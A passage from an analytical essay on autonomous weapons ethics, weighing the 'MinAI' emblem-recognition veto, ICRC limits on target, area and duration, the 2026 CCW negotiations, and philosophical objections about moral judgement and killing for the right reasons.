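MinAI works better in situations its designers didn't predict, which are the weak point of bounded morality. If the designers of a MinAI missile forget about mosques, the missile is as dangerous to mosques as it would be without MinAI, but it is still safer for hospitals.

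### Why the narrow version might be a duty

Galliott and Scholz think armies have a moral obligation to build MinAI. They call MaxAI "supererogatory", meaning good but beyond what duty requires, and add that it might even be unethical.

Part of the case for MinAI is its simplicity. Programmers can write a few fixed prohibitions into the code, and the machine has little to interpret. MaxAI has to turn moral values into rules, apply them to a wide range of inputs and settle conflicts between the rules, and each of these steps can introduce a fatal error. MinAI also keeps the decision to kill closer to a human.

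MinAI also cannot start an attack. If people order a set of attacks *A* and the weapon refuses a subset *R*, it carries out *A* minus *R*, which cannot include a strike that nobody ordered. Adding the veto therefore seems as if it can only help civilians. This argument is strong as long as commanders order the same attacks whether or not the weapon has a veto.

Galliott and Scholz also argued that MinAI could use technology that existed in 2018, while MaxAI was a distant goal. They doubted that neural networks could handle open environments such as roads and battlefields, and that powerful enough computers would fit on a disposable weapon. Their general scepticism about AI now looks mistaken. Their doubt about small computers has held up somewhat better, although the drones in Zaporizhzhia carried a capable commercial computer.

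The claim of duty is plausible because it resembles an ordinary duty of rescue, in which someone who can prevent a terrible harm with little burden ought to do so. But the comparison holds only if the veto works and imposes little burden, and the 2018 article reports no trial. MaxAI also seems to be called "optional" mostly because it is unproven. If it worked, Arkin's argument might imply that armies have a duty to use it too.

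Galliott and Scholz want the veto to become a recommended standard in states' legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. They also want states to share the code and training images, so that poorer armies can use them and researchers can find the flaws.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) turns the moral claim into a legal one. It argues that the Pentagon falls short of its duty to take feasible precautions because it has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and other humanitarian actors. It proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. This would put the veto in the software that suggests targets before launch, when there is more time and computing power, and a person to ask. However, software on the ground cannot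 react to what a missile's camera picks up in the last seconds of flight. Nardacci's *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that leaving out surrender recognition when it is achievable may itself deserve legal scrutiny.

### A missile on its way to a hospital

Suppose intelligence officers have a building on file as an enemy command post. The file is six months old, and a hospital has since moved in and painted a red cross on the roof. The officers load the building's position into a missile and record that they expect no protected object there.

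1. **Perception.** The missile flies at 250 metres a second, and its camera can first make out the cross from 1,500 metres away. That leaves six seconds for everything else.
2. **Abort.** The software compares the cross with the target data. Nobody had told it to expect one, so it overrides the order to attack.
3. **Failsafe.** The missile switches to a fallback that people set before launch. Galliott and Scholz do not spell out what this should be. Disarming the warhead and steering for a patch of empty ground would be one sensible choice, but somebody has to have found the empty ground.
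4. **Log.** The system records what it detected and what it did, so that people can review the decision. A missile that is about to crash would need to transmit this record first.

If the log arrives, the officers learn that their file is wrong before they launch a second missile. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Stored locations may matter at least as much as recognising an emblem. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) discuss the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. The military had the hospital's location on a no-strike list, but the attack was a short-notice operation to defend troops on the ground. Devitt and colleagues also point out that night, dust and cloud can hide an emblem, and that a coloured marking may not stand out on an infrared sensor. A weapon that stored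 the no-strike list would not have needed to detect the marking.

But a stored list of protected sites is only as accurate as its data. In February 2026 an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 165 schoolgirls, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. Internal American investigations reportedly found that people had identified the school as a military base because of outdated data. If the missile had carried a list drawn from the same records, the list would not have prevented the strike. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes software that might help in such a case by comparing the images planners used to estimate civilian harm with more recent ones and flagging what had changed.

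### False emblems

The obvious way to beat the veto is to paint a red cross on an ammunition store. If an army does this to kill, injure or capture an enemy who trusts the emblem, it commits perfidy, a violation of the law of war. Some lawyers think the victim of the deception has to be human, so perfidy may not cover a cross that deceives only a missile. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) argues that this doubt hardly matters for the red cross, because a separate rule bans any improper use of the emblem, whoever or whatever it deceives.

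Galliott and Scholz accept that many fighters ignore the law and offer two more practical replies. First, a red cross is conspicuous, so an army can look for new ones from the air and ask the Red Cross which are genuine. A fake might even help the attacker find the ammunition. Second, the weapon reacts only to *unexpected* emblems. If officers have established that a cross is false, they can record that in the target data, and the missile will ignore it.

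This answer works fairly well for a building. Someone who unrolls a painted sheet as the first missile approaches will probably save the building that day, but the officers will then know about the sheet. The answer is much weaker for a rocket launcher on a truck, because the truck may be gone before anyone has checked with the Red Cross.

The second reply also has a problem that Galliott and Scholz do not discuss. Officers who wrongly believe that a real hospital's emblem is fake can enter the emblem as expected. The missile will then hit the hospital, even though the veto was supposed to catch human mistakes about targets.

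An enemy may also try to damage or jam the missile's sensors. Galliott and Scholz reply that if the target is defending itself, it is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the missile no longer needs its veto. This seems wrong for cities. A jammer that protects a whole district also protects the hospital in it, and a jammed sensor is not evidence about the particular building ahead. (Images altered to fool recognition software are a further problem, and a more technical one.)

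### People without emblems

Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which found that the vast majority came from human error. The attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. Most civilians do not wear a red cross, so presumably few of those harmed had an emblem that a missile could have detected.

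Two cases in Just Security's article show the limits of recognising protected emblems. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone strike killed an aid worker who had been loading water jugs into his car, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. A MinAI missile would have had no emblem to detect. In April 2024, Israeli forces hit a convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen. The convoy was visibly marked, but aid groups often use their own logos, which a recogniser trained only on Geneva Conventions emblems would not detect.

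Surrender and injury are harder still to recognize, because the machine has to interpret what a person is doing. *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott's conference version of the proposal, says only that MinAI would "potentially" cover people who are hors de combat, and describes the recognition problems as ranging from easy to more difficult.

In *A next-generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) try to cover everybody. They suggest training software on bodies and postures to tell a wounded man on the ground from one lying in ambush. More radically, they suggest putting a radio tag in every portable weapon in the world and treating anyone without a tag as protected. They recognise that every country would have to take part. Fighters would also have a strong reason to remove the tags, since they would then be treated as protected.

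Either way, the machine would now have to decide who is a combatant and spare everyone else, which is the full problem of distinction. A weapon that solved it would already do most of what MaxAI is meant to do. MinAI stays simple only because its rules don't cover most civilians. Its defenders can fairly answer that it takes no protection away from those civilians, who still have whatever protection the people choosing the targets give them.

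### Careless commanders and wrong aborts

That answer depends on commanders being as careful as before. An officer who knows that the missile will turn away from hospitals may spend less time checking for them. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, and overseers' incentives already undermine human oversight of AI targeting. Galliott and Scholz (2020), in their chapter *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, discuss "complacency and responsibility transfer" as a possible consequence of MinAI. Their draft code for such weapons holds commanders, developers and defence departments accountable, and calls for a record of each transfer of responsibility between people and machines.

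Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes, five of which would hit marked hospitals by mistake, and the veto stops four of the five. The army would have to become more than five times as careless about marked hospitals before it hit more of them than it did without the veto. But the veto doesn't protect a family in an unmarked apartment block, so any extra carelessness puts them in more danger. If officers became only a little less careful in general, total civilian deaths could rise even as fewer hospitals were bombed.

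If the software wrongly detects an emblem in 1% of the other 995 strikes out of the same 1,000, it will abort about ten lawful attacks. Most people would probably accept missing ten targets to spare four hospitals, especially as the army can usually try again, but a platoon under fire from one of those targets might not. Ten of the 14 aborts would also be mistakes, and officers who see that record are likely to want to turn the software off. Galliott and Scholz's rule about expected emblems would prevent some of these errors, but only those that someone had foreseen.

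### Emblems that a machine can read

The evidence that software can recognise forbidden targets is thin. Galliott and Scholz rely on a test in which a standard image detector recognised every stop sign, even though the signs carried markings meant to fool it. They consider a stop sign similar to a red cross. The result is mildly encouraging, but an army would need to know how often a detector misses a muddy red cross seen at an angle through smoke.

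Another approach is to improve the emblem. By the 1970s the Red Cross had concluded that a visual sign alone was no longer enough, and the 1977 protocol added light and radio signals for medical ships and aircraft. Hinck and colleagues propose something similar for autonomous weapons. They picture two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, that are hard to tell apart except by the small emblems on the medics' vehicle.

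In the scheme proposed by Hinck and colleagues, a hospital constantly sends out a coded radar signal. The weapon receives the signal, confirms with a database that the location is a protected site, sends a radio query to a tag at the hospital, and waits for a reply. It then breaks off and leaves the area. If each of the first four steps worked 95% of the time, all four would work about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Hinck and colleagues suggest that a human could step in when a signal is missing, but a drone without an antenna, like those in Zaporizhzhia, could neither query the database nor ask a human. They have not tested the scheme.

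The project that has got furthest deals with cyberattacks, and no missile seeker uses it. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype digital emblem, developed with ETH Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. The emblem is a cryptographic signature that marks computers and networks as belonging to hospitals or the Red Cross, so that hackers know the law protects them. Several national Red Cross societies have tested it, but testing and refinement will take several more years, and states will have to update the Geneva Conventions' rules to include it.

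A digital emblem would still help against false emblems if somebody adapted it for missiles, because its signature is much harder to fake than a painted one. A thief could move a genuine transmitter from an ambulance to a rocket launcher, but Hinck and colleagues note that the issuer could revoke the emblem.

However, the two designs conflict over how an attacker checks the emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, explain that an attacker must be able to check it without revealing that anyone is looking, just as a soldier can look at a red cross through binoculars. Hinck's weapon has to send a query and wait for an answer, which armies are unlikely to accept because it could warn anyone listening that an attack is coming.

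MinAI is useful mainly to armies that are already trying to obey the law, because none of these emblems would stop an attacker who wants to hit hospitals. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russian and Syrian forces deliberately attacked medical sites in Syria, and a transmitter on the roof would help such forces find the hospital.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

In *Taming the Killer Robot* (2022), Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt want MinAI to inform the design of any autonomous weapon. They would train such weapons to recognise further symbols, such as the Blue Shield on cultural sites, and to end any action against what those symbols protect. There is no obvious reason to leave the veto out of an autonomous weapon, but a veto that worked well on guided missiles would be weak evidence that autonomous weapons are acceptable.

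To refuse an attack on a hospital, the software has to recognise a red cross, but to choose a target, it has to establish that something is a military object. The absence of a red cross is almost no evidence of that. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics of these weapons wrongly treat reliability as one simple measure. A supporter would make the same mistake by treating a high score on recognising emblems as evidence that a weapon can choose targets.

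The veto's usefulness also depends on how well targets are chosen beforehand. Suppose people choose 1,000 targets and get 20 wrong, five of which carry a protective emblem. A veto that blocks every strike on an emblem leaves 15 wrongful strikes. If a machine chooses 1,000 targets and gets 200 wrong, 50 of which carry an emblem, the same veto leaves 150. Galliott and Scholz's original case assumed that normal military targeting would control the remaining risks, but an autonomous weapon takes over part of that targeting. Because the weapon as a whole can now start an attack, the argument that it can only block attacks people have ordered no longer applies.

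The veto would still be valuable for some autonomous weapons. The Harpy finds targets by their radar signals, so it would not detect a cross painted on a roof, but it could carry a list of hospital locations and refuse to dive on any of them. That would stop it from attacking the radar truck in the hospital courtyard, though the enemy could exploit the rule by parking more trucks there once it noticed. The veto would have made no difference for the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because a gas station does not carry a protective emblem.

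## The case for limiting where, when and against what a weapon is used

A drone that only flies over open sea does not need to be able to recognise a school. Some people therefore think the orders for using a weapon matter much more than its reasoning.

The best-known version of this view comes from the ICRC, which wants a treaty to limit the weapons' targets, area and hours.

### The Red Cross position

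The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. In a paper written to persuade governments, it says the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons", only the most unacceptable ones (ICRC, 2026).

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, those whose effects users cannot foresee well enough to keep within the law. An obvious example would be a drone that kept learning after launch and so changed what it classified as a tank.

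The other ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The trigger wording closely follows that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines.

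This ban depends on what triggers the weapon, not on who dies. A drone that targets tanks would stay legal even though it kills the crew, but the same drone would become illegal if somebody programmed it to target the outline of a walking man. The ban draws this line because an enemy tank is a military object whoever is inside, while a man's outline doesn't show whether he is a soldier, a farmer, or a soldier who has just surrendered. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also worries that police forces would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

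Part of the objection applies regardless of error rates. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked for a combination of limits on all other autonomous weapons. They would attack only certain types of object, for a limited time, over a limited area and a limited number of times. They would operate only where there are no civilians, under a human supervisor who could step in and switch them off.

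The ICRC's proposal would rule out all three of Arkin's example missions, because room clearing, countersniper work and guarding a demilitarised zone all involve targeting people.

### What each limit does to the chance of a wrongful attack

A rough formula helps here. Suppose a weapon searches an area of *A* square kilometres for *T* hours. In each square kilometre it comes across *d* civilian people or objects an hour, and it mistakes a share *m* of them for targets. The expected number of wrongful attacks per mission is then

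*W* = *A* × *T* × *d* × *m*

Say the weapon searches 100 square kilometres for 10 hours, *d* is 0.01 and *m* is 1%. It comes across 10 civilian objects and attacks 0.1 of them on average, or one in every ten missions. If the commander cuts the mission to 20 square kilometres and two hours, *W* falls to 0.004, or one in every 250 missions. (All the numbers here are invented.)

This improvement is partly an illusion, because if enemy tanks are spread evenly over the area, the weapon also finds 25 times fewer of them on the shorter mission. An army that wants to destroy the same number of tanks will fly 25 times as many missions, and the total number of wrongful attacks will be the same as before. A small area helps mainly when the commander picks one with many tanks and few civilians.

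Another advantage of a short mission is that the commander's information is still fresh. If there is a 1% chance each hour that civilians will enter an area that was empty at launch, the chance that they have arrived is 2% after two hours and 21% after a day.

Limits on the type of target reduce *m*. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The law also lets armies attack ordinary objects because of their location, intended purpose or current use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus looks the same after the soldiers get off, so even a weapon with perfect recognition would attack it. Tanks very rarely turn into civilian objects during a mission. But a limit on target types doesn't protect people in an apartment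 block when a tank is parked beside it.

A cap on the number of attacks limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake, though it doesn't make the first attack less likely to be wrong. This matters more for software than for soldiers, because every copy of a program has the same faults. If the software mistakes one model of tractor for a rocket launcher, a single-shot drone destroys one tractor, while a hundred drones running the same software could destroy most of the tractors in a district.

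Keeping the weapon away from civilians is probably the most powerful limit because it reduces *d*. When *d* is close to zero, even poor software with a high *m* will hurt few if any civilians. Over a city, where *d* is large, *m* would have to be tiny to keep the harm that low.

Supervision reduces the remaining risk. A supervisor who stops half of the wrongful attacks halves *W*. But supervision requires a working radio link and enough time to react. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so they had no radio link.

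### Open sea and empty desert

Some lawyers argue that limits of this kind can make autonomous weapons lawful without a new treaty. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, made this case in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They distinguish between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and an unlawful use of a weapon. The law bans a weapon as indiscriminate only if nobody could direct it at a military target in any setting. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still pass that test, because an army could use it against a tank formation in a remote desert or warships far from any shipping lane, where there are no civilians for it to confuse with the enemy. Sending the same weapon along a road with both military and civilian traffic would be illegal, but this would be a reason to forbid only that use.

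The argument is sound, and it supports bounded morality because the machine needs almost no judgement. But it shows only that lawful settings exist, not that armies would keep the weapon in them. Some judgement is still needed even at sea with no civilians nearby, because a warship's crew may surrender or be in the water beside their burning ship, and the law protects them in both cases.

The key disagreement between these lawyers and the ICRC is whether an autonomous weapon may hunt an infantry company alone in the desert. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning, it lawfully could, since no civilians are nearby. The ICRC would forbid it, partly because some of the soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. I think the ICRC is right only if the weapon cannot recognise surrender, and so far nobody has shown one that can.

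*Brave New Warfare* (Larkin, 2011), a naval officer's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, draws the line in nearly the same place as the ICRC. It examines whether combat drones should choose their own targets, and concludes that such aircraft suit conventional wars but are more problematic in counterinsurgency. In Larkin's view, lethal autonomy works best against enemy aircraft and weapon systems in "highly scripted environments", and not against people. A strike on air defences that planners have mapped for weeks would presumably count as highly scripted, while a patrol through a village would not. Larkin did not test this argument in a trial, but the thesis is some evidence that the limits make military as well as humanitarian sense.

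### The American directive

The US Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives a good reason to regulate how weapons are used instead of the weapons themselves. It treats autonomy as depending on how precisely people specify the target, by place, time and description, and how freely the weapon may act after that. The same weapon can therefore be more autonomous on one mission than on another. The report warns that lawmakers may go wrong if they judge each weapon by its most autonomous setting instead of defining acceptable conditions of use for all weapons.

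American policy sets some of these limits. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

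Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised defences that protect a base or a crewed ship from incoming missiles. These defences are exempt only if they target objects, so a weapon that selects people as targets must go through the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

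The directive therefore limits deployment, but the Pentagon sets its own limits. The directive does not ban targeting people, list permitted targets, or set a maximum area or duration. A weapon that hunts for targets over 1,000 square kilometres for a week still satisfies the clause on time and area if the commander intended it to do so.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of operations.

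The group then spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a fuller text, as its chair recalled in a UN transcript. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, contains much of the ICRC's list. It prohibits the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under it, states should restrict targets, duration, area and the number of attacks, and keep each weapon within a defined perimeter. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. The text doesn't ban weapons that target people.

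A clause in the December text also restricts the weapons to "military objects". The ICRC treats this as equivalent to its own limit, which covers only objects that are military by nature, although the clause is worded more loosely. By July 2026 the restriction was gone from the draft. The ICRC asked states to restore it and to add a ban on targeting people, but said the draft was already a strong enough basis for negotiations.

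On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but that states could use it as a starting point for negotiations.

In September 2025, 42 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the membership. Midway through the CCW's review conference in November, the campaign counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument, though Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

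Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed treaty negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia and the United States were the main opponents. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. NPR also lists Israel among the countries reluctant to accept binding rules.

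The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with an argument over wording. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the proposed mandate at about two in the morning was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

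The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". It looks more like a setback for the ICRC's proposal, which combines prohibitions and restrictions, because the mandate doesn't commit the group to either. The group may still include them, but Russia or the United States can veto the result.

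### Objections to the limits

Empty places do not always stay empty, especially in a war. Families flee along desert tracks because there is no fighting there, and fishing boats may enter a stretch of sea that was clear in the morning. This objection is strong against any single limit but weaker against several limits together, which is how the ICRC proposes to use them. A weapon that attacks only warships should ignore the fishing boat if it recognises targets correctly, and a two-hour mission leaves little time for the boat to arrive. The combined limits give less protection to a family sheltering beside a tank. A supervisor might notice them, but if the weapon has no radio link, their safety depends on the mission being short.

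Another objection is that a ban on targeting people would remove much of the weapons' military value. Infantry do a large part of the fighting in most wars, and an army short of soldiers may want machines to hold a trench line or guard a perimeter. The ban would sacrifice some of that value, but less than it first appears, because it would still allow weapons whose targets a human has approved. Those weapons can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link, which is one of the main attractions of autonomy. The army would lose the ability to send weapons to look for people no operator has seen. Mistakes about civilians and surrendering soldiers are also most likely in those searches, so it is hard to keep their military value without the danger.

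The complaint about vagueness is the most serious. Governments can accept words such as "context-appropriate" and "adequately" without changing what they do. At the September session, for example, Türkiye put on record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

Even what counts as one weapon is unclear. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that the September definition covers any "combination" of weapons and other components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change during the battle. A cap of five attacks could then apply to each drone or to the whole network.

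Defenders of general wording can fairly argue that a fixed limit on area or duration would usually be wrong. Fifty square kilometres is a small patch of ocean but a very large part of a city. The law of war already relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which military lawyers apply every day. But this argument doesn't explain why the July draft left out two clearer limits. An inspector could check whether a weapon's target profile represents a person, or whether its target library contains anything besides tanks and radars. If a treaty contained only the flexible limits, a state could let a weapon search 1,000 square kilometres for a month and report that it had restricted both area and duration.

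## The case that following rules is not enough

Arkin and most defenders of limits on use judge an autonomous weapon mainly by what it hits. They are satisfied if it destroys tanks and leaves families alone. Some philosophers and lawyers object, either because they doubt that anyone could write good enough rules or because they think it would be wrong to let a machine kill even a lawful target under perfect rules.

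### Moral judgement may not fit into rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Deciding rightly whether to kill somebody takes moral judgement.
2. No list of rules can replace moral judgement, because somebody always has to judge whether a rule applies and when to make an exception.
3. An autonomous weapon can only follow the rules its programmers give it.
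4. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot be relied on to decide rightly whether to kill somebody.

*Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their paper, explains why the weapon itself would need this judgement. People expect soldiers to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An autonomous weapon operates without direct human guidance, so no human can do this for it at the moment of attack.

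Philosophers with very different moral theories accept that rules need judgement. John Stuart Mill, who thought that right actions are those that produce the most happiness, held that human affairs are too complicated for rules without exceptions. Followers of Immanuel Kant, who base morality on duty, also leave much to people's own judgement.

Applying the law of war takes judgment. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) contrasts it with chess, where a move is either legal or not. For example, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC's guidance sets three conditions for this. The act must be likely to cause military harm or to hurt protected people, the harm must follow in one causal step, and the act must be meant to help one side against the other. Suppose a farmer drives sacks to some fighters. If the sacks hold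 flour, he keeps his protection. If they hold ammunition for a gun that is firing at that moment, he probably loses it, but he probably keeps it if he is driving the same ammunition from a factory to a port. A good sensor might detect what is in the sacks, but somebody still has to judge how direct the harm is.

Sparrow thinks the problem is more fundamental because ethics is "a realm of meanings". The same act of shooting a man can be murder, self-defence or lawful combat, and telling these apart requires a grasp of intention, rights and legitimacy. Sparrow thinks Arkin's governor is based on an impoverished kind of ethics, with clear rules in a clear order of priority.

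In the simulated funeral, the governor protected the mourners only because a rule about cultural property covered the cemetery. None of the constraints printed in Arkin's paper would have protected them beside an ordinary road, but the paper prints only some of the governor's constraints, so another might have.

A programmer could add the rule "do not attack funerals", but would then have to define a funeral. Four soldiers digging a hole beside a body may be burying a friend or hiding a murder. A procession of 200 people may be carrying rockets in the coffin. The law does not generally protect enemy soldiers just because they are at a funeral, so copying the law into code more carefully would not produce this rule. People who dislike the idea of bombing mourners are thinking about grief more than cultural property.

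Defenders of bounded morality can concede nearly all of this, because they need rules only for the few situations the weapon will meet. Asaro accepts that artificial intelligence does better when people carefully restrict and simplify a problem. Sparrow lists some restricted problems in which military objects are relatively easy to tell from civilian ones, including anti-submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on artillery or air defences. If the fighting stays in a separate area and victory there matters enough, he thinks it might be possible to guarantee that destroying any military object there would be justified. He makes an exception for enemies who have surrendered or are too badly damaged to fight, because a machine may fail to recognise them.

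The argument therefore counts heavily against room clearing and hardly at all against hunting submarines.

This argument is also partly dated, because current AI systems learn from examples. Asaro mostly had in mind programs that apply explicit rules, and Sparrow was criticising one such program, the governor. A language model can produce a sensible answer about whether a gathering is a funeral without being given a definition. We can therefore no longer conclude that a machine cannot have judgement just because people cannot write judgement down. But one of the governor's main attractions is that people can read its rules and see which one blocked an attack, and a weapon that relied on learned judgement would lose that.

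Some engineers suggest that the weapon should consult a human about any moral question it cannot answer. Sparrow objects that recognising a hard moral question takes as much judgement as answering it. This seems too strong, because a new nurse can often tell that a case is beyond her without knowing how to treat it. Similarly, a weapon programmed to consult a human about anything that isn't a submarine needs very little moral judgement. Sparrow's objection works better for the funeral, because a weapon that detects only a group of enemy soldiers has detected nothing that would trigger a consultation.

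The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Death Machines* (2018), worries more broadly that technical ways of thinking have come to limit how people think about the ethics of war. If engineers can program ethics, people may start to treat only the programmable parts as ethics. Asaro similarly warns against redefining morality to suit what machines can do. With the governor's table of permitted damage, for example, officers may argue about whether a convoy rates a 2 or a 3 instead of whether to kill the people in the taxi. But armies already use damage estimates and cut-offs when human pilots drop the bombs, so autonomous weapons would at most make an old habit worse.

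### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have another argument, which applies even to a machine that always picks the right target:

1. Killing a lawful target is morally worse if the killer does not act for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for moral reasons at all.
3. Therefore, it is morally worse for a machine to kill a lawful target than for a conscientious soldier to do so.

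Purves and colleagues support the first claim with two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who follows every rule but feels nothing about killing. The other is a racist who enlisted because he hates the enemy's race, but who shoots only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if a decent soldier would have killed the same people. Armies let in some sociopaths by accident, but Purves and colleagues think it would be much worse to recruit them in large numbers on purpose, and that fielding autonomous weapons would be like doing so.

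Sparrow makes a related argument about respect, based on the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel holds that even someone trying to kill an enemy must treat him as a person, which requires a reason that concerns him, such as his being a combatant. When an autonomous weapon selects a man as its target, it seems that nobody has decided whether he in particular should die.

Owuamanam (2026) makes a religious argument that following rules is not enough in *The machines must not choose who dies*. Eberechukwu Owuamanam is training to be a Jesuit priest and has done humanitarian work in Nigeria. The essay was a guest post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, so it does not state the organisation's position. It discusses Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, which he presented in May 2026. According to Owuamanam, the Pope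 warned that delegating decisions about force to machines undermines the basis for justifying a war. Owuamanam adds that although a human may authorise the weapon, no one "holds that death in conscience and chooses it" when the victim dies.

The best reply to all three, which Sparrow states himself, is that we do not require this of every soldier or missile. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If that officer can still respect the people the missile kills, then presumably so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

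In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) develops this reply. The person who programs a weapon chooses to attack enemy combatants, and the machine chooses only which combatant to attack. An artilleryman who fires a mortar at enemy lines leaves that smaller choice to chance, yet few people think the mortar violates the dignity of the combatant it kills.

During the Kosovo war, as Leveringhaus points out, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on people they never saw. The pilots were in little danger, and it is hard to believe that many were thinking about the value of each life below. This weakens the argument one could make in reply, that the artilleryman at least understands what death is and may be risking his own life.

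Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine instead of a human should make a significant moral difference. Purves and Jenkins also co-wrote the 2015 paper on right reasons.

That paper addresses the difficulty in the case of landmines. Imagine a mine that can tell soldiers from civilians and goes off only under soldiers. The objection applies to this mine because it selects its victims without acting for the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't select its victims at all. Purves and colleagues accept this, and add that the discriminating mine might still be better overall because it spares civilians. Their position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that a moral objection carries much weight if it applies to the mine that spares children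 and not to the one that maims them.

One of Sparrow's two defenses of the idea of respect is that a sufficiently independent machine may break the link between the officer and the victim, so that nobody is responsible for the death. Leveringhaus replies that a commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. States can also pay for harm that no commander ordered, as the United States did after one of its soldiers, Robert Bales, left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians.

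The other defence relies on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime even though it causes him no pain, because it expresses contempt for him. What counts as contempt depends partly on what a society thinks, and Sparrow cites a survey showing strong public hostility to robots being allowed to kill. He concludes that the philosophical case is weaker than critics have claimed but still strong enough to support a ban.

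This is the better of the two defences, because it explains why a robot might be worse than a mortar even if it kills in much the same way. But conventions change, and if people got used to autonomous weapons, using one would no longer express contempt and Sparrow's reason for a ban would weaken. Leveringhaus also warns that disgust is a poor guide, because people often find harmless things disgusting and tolerate harmful ones.

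### Mercy and the freedom not to fire

In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but said he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot Fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature".

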